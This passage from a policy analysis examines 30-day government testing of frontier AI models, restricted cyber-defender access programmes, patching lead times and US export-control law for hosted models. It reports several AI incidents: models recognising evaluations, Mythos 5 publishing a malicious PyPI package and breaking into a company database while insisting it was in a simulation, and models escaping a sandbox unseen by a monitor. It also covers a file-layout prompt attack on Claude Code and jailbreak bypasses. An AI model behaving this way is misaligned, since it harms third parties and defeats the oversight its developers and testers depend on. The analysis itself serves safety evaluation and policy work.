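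| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 2% |

In the second row, testers will probably find nothing, but outsiders will probably find a jailbreak within a month. The last two rows would look almost identical to testers, although one carries nine times the risk of the other. To be 95% confident that outsiders had no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 1.2 million hours, or almost 5,000 people working eight hours a day for 30 days.

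Real attackers differ from the ones in this example. Most have less skill than professional testers, and the developer can watch for attacks and close accounts. But attackers also share techniques, keep trying for months and think of methods that the testers didn't. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, nobody had by 30 June, and the model also withstood FAR.AI's test in July. Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass within days of the launch, and its seriousness is still in dispute.

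Testers can also miss a danger by trying the wrong attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming tool. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. If those 720 runs had been a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.5%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He laid out files so that the model's own sensible steps led it to run his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. More runs of the original 72 scenarios would not have revealed this weakness.

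Even a correct finding can go out of date. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious just before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so to judge how dangerous it is, a tester must also check what else attackers can use at the time.

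### Models that suspect a test

A hacking exercise shows whether a model can hack. Finding out whether it will misbehave when it gets the opportunity is "a significantly harder scientific problem", according to UK AISI. A model that recognises a test may not act as it would in ordinary use.

In 2025, UK AISI built coding scenarios that the models it tested could not reliably tell from real use. Later models have been more likely to suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its predecessors at noticing tests, and that Mythos Preview seemed more aware of them than Opus 4.6. The highest figure so far is from the institute's December 2026 report. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),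 a Chinese news summary of the report.

The 96% figure counts the runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it was sure or acted differently as a result. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looks for signs that suspicion shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without one, nobody knows whether the test results are too favourable, or by how much. Testers could find out more by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal a test.

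Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In a later assessment, Anthropic described how Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cyber exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

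Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later replayed parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company first attributed the attack to honest confusion, but now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

UK AISI's study of its own July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning states that nothing is real. This is sensible because a tester who accepts that excuse will dismiss the behaviour the test was meant to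 find.

Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release did not warn of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that had no permitted solution. Once the company knew what to look for and built such an exercise, the danger was easy to measure. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about 30%.

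Rare behaviour is easier to miss. In the July incident, unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had more than a 40% chance of seeing none.

Testers can look for hidden intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. UK AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment for running software) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier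 models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs overall, so it escaped unnoticed in a much smaller share of all runs.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when a model needs to reason at length to misbehave.

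### What happens before the review begins

The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover the months when a company's staff may already be using a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

The Mythos 5 attack was one of four incidents that Anthropic found in its regular pre-release tests. Another involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, which broke into outside systems and stopped after identifying them as real. A review tied to a launch would not cover a model that its developer doesn't plan to launch. A third incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it when first searching its records and found it only after discovering more transcripts in August.

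Companies check models before their own staff use them widely, but these checks can be very short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while monitoring internal use. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission regularly.

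Government testers can study part of the problem by imitating a company's internal work. UK AISI gave pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 simulated safety research to do and checked whether they would sabotage it. Testers could run this kind of test before internal use begins if the developer handed over the model that early. But the test can't show what the company's staff have already let the model do, so officials would need records from inside the company to find that out.

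### What 30 days can establish

In 30 days, testers can prove that a model has a dangerous skill by watching it use that skill. They can also compare it with earlier models and find safeguards that are easy to break. Any of these findings could justify delaying a launch. A month without bad findings is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the tests can't rule out a universal jailbreak or show what the model will do with next year's tools.

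More testing time has limited benefit. The abandoned first version of the executive order allowed 90 days. In the worked example, tripling the hours would lower the limit on *p* only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. If the true figure is near that limit, outsiders would still be almost certain to find a jailbreak.

The testers may not have the full 30 days either. After its July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

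A published record of predictions would show how useful these tests are. Before each release, testers would write down their predictions for the next six months: how much effort a universal jailbreak would take, which attacks the model could complete with better tools, and how often it would act without permission in real use. They could keep sensitive predictions sealed until the six months were over, then publish them alongside the actual outcomes.

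UK AISI's simulations imply that GPT-6 Astra is likely to make more unauthorised attacks in real use than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could check this against its own logs. Anthropic has scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of further incidents, which shows that a search on this scale is possible. Outsiders would need to check the results, since each company would be counting its own failures.

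The forecasts would also have to beat a simple guess that each new model will behave like the one before it. At the recent pace of about six frontier releases a quarter, a year would provide about 24 cases for this comparison. If the testers did clearly better than the guess, officials would have good reason to delay a launch on a tester's warning. If they did no better, the main benefit of a 30-day review would be the time it gives defenders to prepare.

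## Does restricted early access give defenders a useful lead?

A head start helps defenders only if they repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model. In 2026, defenders with early access found flaws very quickly, but many of those flaws went unrepaired for months.

### How a company vets trusted users

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 and several other models to security professionals with some cyber safeguards relaxed. Its public guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access.

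| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
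| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply their address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and organisations must confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks and give evidence of its experience, such as staff certifications or a past test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

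The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for red teams. With red-team access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Filters against biological misuse stay on in every tier, and Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

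Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers are exempt, which leaves the company with less evidence if someone abuses their account. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but a former user would still know about any flaws the model had already found.

### From chosen partners to open applications

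Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, was much more selective. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Another 40 or so organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too (Fortune, 2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, the company merged Glasswing and its older verification programme into the three tiers, according to Todd's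 *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

OpenAI aimed for a wider group from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme opened in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could prove they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks from vetted users. OpenAI still bans them from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission.

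| | Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Anthropic's current programme | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 |
| Route to access | Anthropic selected organisations | Organisations and individuals apply | Individuals verify their identity; companies request access for teams |
| Participants | About 50, then about 200 | Unclear | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned in April |

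The OpenAI figures come from Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) and describe a plan, so the actual numbers may differ.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

By 22 May, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so the true number is probably higher. It is unclear how many of these flaws the partners have fixed.

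The evidence is better for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, because the company keeps a public ledger of the results. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck and a critic of the project, analysed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and published details of 7,349. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, about 5,300 remain, and the ledger marks 217 of them (4%) as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

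The ledger probably omits some fixes. Garrity counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger. Anthropic also says that some people who maintain open-source projects fix flaws without announcing it. But even if the real number of fixes were several times higher, most of the flaws would remain unfixed.

The main shortage is of people to check the reports. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If those reviews took the six months since April, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace.

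Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the work of checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reported on 34 of the findings he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. Other maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

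Repairs are faster when companies fix their own code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its scanning tool, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to everyone, so these repairs did not depend on restricted access.

The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 set up under the Treasury could speed up repairs. If several companies found the same flaw, it could combine their reports into one for the maintainer. This would have helped with the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. It could also tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. It is unclear what the clearinghouse has done in the six months since the order.

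### How long the lead lasts

The useful lead is the time until attackers get a comparable model, minus the time defenders need to find and fix vulnerabilities and install the patches. The most reliable way for attackers to get such a model is to download one.

In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was about four months on tasks that test a single skill and seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. Finding a flaw in source code is closer to a single-skill task, so the four-month gap may be more relevant here. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer estimate.

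The newest comparison falls within UK AISI's range. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally well on three simulated networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

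The defenders' side is harder to estimate. The figures below combine two published values with two assumed ones.

| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | Assumed; most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their first month |
| Check and report it | 30 | Assumed |
| Write a patch | 14 | Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview |
| Install the patch in half of cases | 107 | Median reported by Moody's for flaws with no known attacks |
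| Total | 181 | |

Moody's found that the median installation time for patches was 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use, as reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data are from February 2026, before the surge in flaws found by AI, so current times may be different.

Three cases show how much the answer depends on the defender. The first is software that updates itself, assuming installation takes seven days. The second is the typical case in the table. The third is a flaw that goes unreviewed for an extra 180 days, also an assumption. Each month has 30 days, and a minus sign means that attackers get a comparable model before defenders have finished.

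| Gap between closed and open-weight models | Automatic updates (81 days) | Typical installation (181 days) | Long wait for review (361 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 days | −91 days | −271 days |
| 5 months | 69 days | −31 days | −211 days |
| 7 months | 129 days | 29 days | −151 days |
| 9 months | 189 days | 89 days | −91 days |

With a three-month lead, only software that updates itself is ready in time, and only just. Software makers conventionally get up to 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so a company that used all of that time would have no lead left. With a nine-month lead, the typical organisation has about three months to spare. A flaw that waits too long for review stays open in every case.

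Early access can still help when the lead is negative. If attackers got the model on the same day as defenders, the typical organisation would be exposed for up to 181 days. A five-month head start would cut this to 31 days. The example assumes attackers find and use a flaw as soon as they have the model, but in practice they need time too.

But attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. They could jailbreak a hosted one, and FAR.AI found cheap bypasses for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that some hosted models are poorly protected. Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched. According to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), attacks on serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 began three days after disclosure on average. An organisation that takes 107 days to install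 a patch could therefore be in danger whether or not attackers have a better model.

Many attacks use flaws that have been public for much longer. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed use in an attack. This median covers old and new flaws, while the three-day average covers only flaws that attackers began to use that quarter. Both figures suggest that installing fixes faster would prevent more attacks than finding more flaws.

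So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. Garrity knows of attacks on only two of the 442. The low number could mean that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time, that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the attacks have yet to come. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam of Microsoft, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws, so a few well-chosen fixes may matter more than thousands of others.

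### Who is left out

Smaller organisations have reason to complain about restricted access. The data company HaystackID argued in a newsletter that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners in June. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

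Outsiders can benefit when those with early access find and fix flaws. A hospital rarely searches its software's code, so it gains more if the supplier has the model and sends out a patch. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic also changed its confidentiality terms in May so that partners could publish what they found. But the hospital still needs IT staff to install the patch, and early access to Mythos doesn't give it more of them.

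The access rules have also become more open. An individual researcher can now apply for Defense Access, and since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also promises $35 million in credits for open-source security. The security requirements are still a barrier, and they are hardest to meet for the organisations with the weakest security. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing.

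Foreign defenders have had some access from early on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing in June. But their access depends on Washington as well as Anthropic, as the June directive showed.

### Leaks and political choice

Letting in more defenders makes a leak more likely. If we assume that each organisation has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year and that leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one over six months is about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. In June, US officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

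The seat limits and monitoring reduce this risk. Anthropic can close a stolen account, but a stolen list of unpatched flaws does more lasting damage. Most partners search mainly their own software, which limits what a thief could get from any one of them. Anthropic is a more attractive target because it holds about 30,000 unpublished findings, although some will be duplicates or mistakes.

The US government helps choose users, which creates a risk of political favouritism. It reviews applications for the top tier, and it approved partners for June's GPT-5.6 preview. Anthropic now publishes fairly detailed criteria for its first two tiers, which makes favouritism there easier to detect. However, refused applicants can only reapply to the same company.

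### Measuring whether the head start reduces harm

A count of flaws found is a poor measure of harm, because a flaw stays dangerous until people install the patch. Developers and their partners could instead record when they found each serious flaw, when the patch came out, when half of the affected systems had it and when the first attack occurred. They could publish combined figures without identifying any unpatched software.

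Testers could also measure the lead directly by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on software as it stood in April to see which of the Glasswing flaws it finds. For each of those flaws, they would check whether a patch existed when Moonshot published the weights in November, and how many systems had installed it. The head start worked for those flaws if most systems had been patched by then. If most had not, the restriction delayed attackers without giving defenders enough time.

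To find out whether early access prevents attacks, researchers would need a comparison group. Anthropic cannot scan and review every open-source project at once, so it could choose at random which ones go first and compare them with similar projects that wait. Attacks are too rare for a small trial to show whether early access prevents them. If attackers normally exploit 0.45% of flaws, the share that Garrity found, researchers would need about 10,000 flaws in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 50% drop in that rate. A smaller trial could still show whether the first group had installed more of its patches by the time a comparable open-weight model came out.

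## Can export controls keep a model inside a border?

Defenders keep their head start only while attackers have nothing as good, so governments have a reason to keep a model in the country. Export law is the American government's strongest tool for this. But it is doubtful that the law covers people who only use a model on its developer's servers, and the developer may not be able to tell which users are foreign.

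A French engineer living in California on a work visa might use Fable 5 through her employer's Anthropic account to find bugs in the company's software. If the model runs on servers in Oregon, her questions and the answers never leave the United States. Anthropic would still have needed an export licence to serve her under the June directive.

She could not lawfully keep using the model because she was on a visa. According to *Deemed exports*, a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. With a green card, she could lawfully have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for anyone.

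### Weights, access and answers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS writes the regulations. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the United States. It also covers deemed exports, but only of "technology" or source code. Releasing either to the engineer would count as an export to France, her country of citizenship.

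BIS's *Part 734* defines "release" fairly narrowly. A release occurs only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. How the law applies to Fable 5 therefore depends on what officials are trying to control.

| What officials might control | What the engineer receives | How export law applies |
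|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, because they stay on the server | Sending a controlled copy abroad is an export |
| Use of the running model | Access through her employer's account | Not an export, on BIS's traditional view of hosted software |
| Particular answers | Text and code | An answer containing controlled technology could be a deemed export |

Export law applies most clearly to model weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and a copy sent to a data centre in Paris would plainly leave the country. If the engineer worked for Anthropic, giving her access to the files would probably be a deemed export.

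Deemed exports do not include object code. Rozenshtein compared weights to object code in the debate over free speech. If a court made the same comparison in export law, foreign employees in California could handle the weights without a licence, but sending the weights abroad would still require one.

Export controls fit poorly with remote use of a running model. BIS issued advisory opinions on remote computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The bureau's position, as summarised in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), is that a company that lets foreigners use software on an American server exports nothing, as long as they cannot download the software and do not receive code,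 a licence key or controlled technology.

A user who sends a prompt gets a reply but doesn't see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating this exchange as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The essay relies partly on a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. If the essay is right, the Commerce Department had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States. Its authority to cut off users abroad would also be doubtful, since they receive only the model's replies.

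Her password doesn't change this. The regulations require a licence to share a password only if the person sharing it knows that this will release controlled software or technology. The engineer's password opens a chat window but gives her no way to copy the weights.

Export law also exempts published software and technology. According to the Harvard essay, this exemption gives Anthropic a plausible defence because Fable 5 was widely available. That seems optimistic, since the public could buy access to Fable 5 but could not obtain the software itself. The exemption suits open-weight models much better, so a developer that publishes its weights may face less risk under export law than one that keeps them and sells access.

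### The two grounds of the June directive

In his letter, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach certain users. BIS's older "is informed" letters on chips, which Just Security describes, concerned weapons of mass destruction.

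BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* is narrow. It covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of an organisation such as Russia's GRU. The bureau reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little prospect of getting a licence for ordinary customers.

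France is not on the list, and the engineer works on commercial software. To justify requiring a licence for her, the department would have to argue that any foreigner's account could give one of these organisations access to the models. People do share accounts, but Americans can do so as well as foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports on the models' offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but it found no precedent for using this section to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

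The other ground was section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It names no countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Section 4817, however, requires the president to run "a regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify such technologies (U.S. Code, *Title 50*). The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's rules on agency review and public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that the letter needed no interagency review. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't show that officials could skip the process in section 4817.

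The department therefore had a quick power meant for a few countries and a broader one with a slower procedure. Neither defines using a hosted model as an export.

Sanctions law would have raised different problems. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, so remote access is less of an obstacle than under export law. But Congress has barred the use of sanctions law against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay describes it as an even weaker basis than export law.

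### The government's best arguments

Distillation is the strongest reason to think that access can amount to a transfer, because it lets a foreign developer acquire some of Fable 5's abilities without any weights crossing a border. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China would copy Mythos this way.

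The Harvard essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

This reply works better for the engineer than for a user in Paris, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But distillation also requires a large number of answers. The few hundred questions she asks in a month would be of little use for training a rival model, while a coordinated group could collect millions. The argument therefore supports restricting mass collection but gives little reason to require a licence for each foreign user.

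Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's answers are themselves exports. Suppose the engineer asked for the unpublished details needed to build a controlled weapon part, and Fable 5 supplied them. The reply would give her technology in writing. An American colleague would need a licence to email her the same details, so it would be odd to exempt the reply only because it came from a model. BIS's opinions on hosted software don't rule out this theory, since they assume that the user receives no controlled technology.

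This is a better legal argument than distillation, but it covers much less. A repaired payroll program, for example, is not controlled technology. To ban every answer because some might be controlled, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute in June. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. It imposed the licence requirement on the two models and, as Mayer Brown points out, identified no controlled item that they would help someone develop or use.

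### A rule on weights that nobody enforced

The Biden administration had tried to control weights through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added an entry, 4E091, to the control list for certain model weights (Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025)). The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Based on Kaplan's account of how much computing Anthropic uses, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

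The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it took another 18 months to repeal it formally. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, repealed the rule and noted that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the entry for weights. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control on weights that officials had said they would not enforce. Even full enforcement would not have affected the engineer, who never received any weights.

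The November rule covers remote use, but only of chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Wiley thinks this narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely reversing it. The licence requirement applies to the shipment of chips, so the same method would not work for Fable 5 on an American server, where Anthropic ships nothing.

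### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the gap directly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action by June. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless it becomes law by early January 2027.

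A related Senate bill has the same name but is much narrower, and the two would treat the engineer differently.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of certain countries, including China |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States |
| What they use | Any item under US export jurisdiction, over a network | An item on the control list, through rented cloud infrastructure |
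| Finding required | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| The French engineer | Covered, if the Commerce Secretary makes the finding | Not covered |

The House version of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would count the engineer's use as remote access because she is in California and the server is in Oregon. It also covers access that a company allows through negligence, so Anthropic would have to take reasonable care over who its users were. The 2025 Senate version would not cover her on any count in the table, and it would expire after ten years.

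Critics of the June directive treat the bills as evidence that the department lacks this power. The Senate sponsors wrote that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This is only moderate support for the critics, because legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bureau's opinions are better evidence.

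### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American start-up that makes litigation software, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company had employees in Canada and had built its product around Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)) and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop officials from enforcing it.

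The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can act "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Another customer's suit could also end without a ruling if officials again lifted an order before a court ruled on it.

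### Finding out who is foreign

A clear legal power would not have solved Anthropic's practical problem on 12 June. When the engineer logs in, the company sees an American business account and an internet address in California. A photo ID would not help much, because California issues driving licences to foreign residents. She would have to show a passport or immigration papers, but many Americans have no passport to prove their own citizenship.

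Anthropic could require business customers to certify which of their employees are foreign persons, since employers already have to check each employee's right to work before hiring them. This would take weeks to arrange and would not work for people who pay for their own accounts.

Even an accurate check would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose Anthropic checked 10 million users in the United States, 5% of them foreign persons, and got 1% of each group wrong. It would let through 5,000 of the 500,000 foreign persons and lock out 95,000 of the 9.5 million other users. A stricter check would let through fewer foreign persons but would probably lock out more of the other users.

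These figures depend on people telling the truth. Someone abroad could use a stolen American account or route their traffic through an address in California. Resellers such as OpenRouter also pass on requests from their own customers, so the developer may know little about the person who wrote them. It is unclear how many foreign users reach American models in these ways. A nationality rule makes these methods riskier and more expensive, but it is much less likely to stop a spy with a false identity than an engineer who gives her real name.

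After Lutnick's letter of 26 June, an engineer's nationality no longer mattered if her employer was on the list of "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so for four days a foreign employee of a listed company could lawfully use that model but not the public one, which had more safeguards.

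### Foreign staff at American developers

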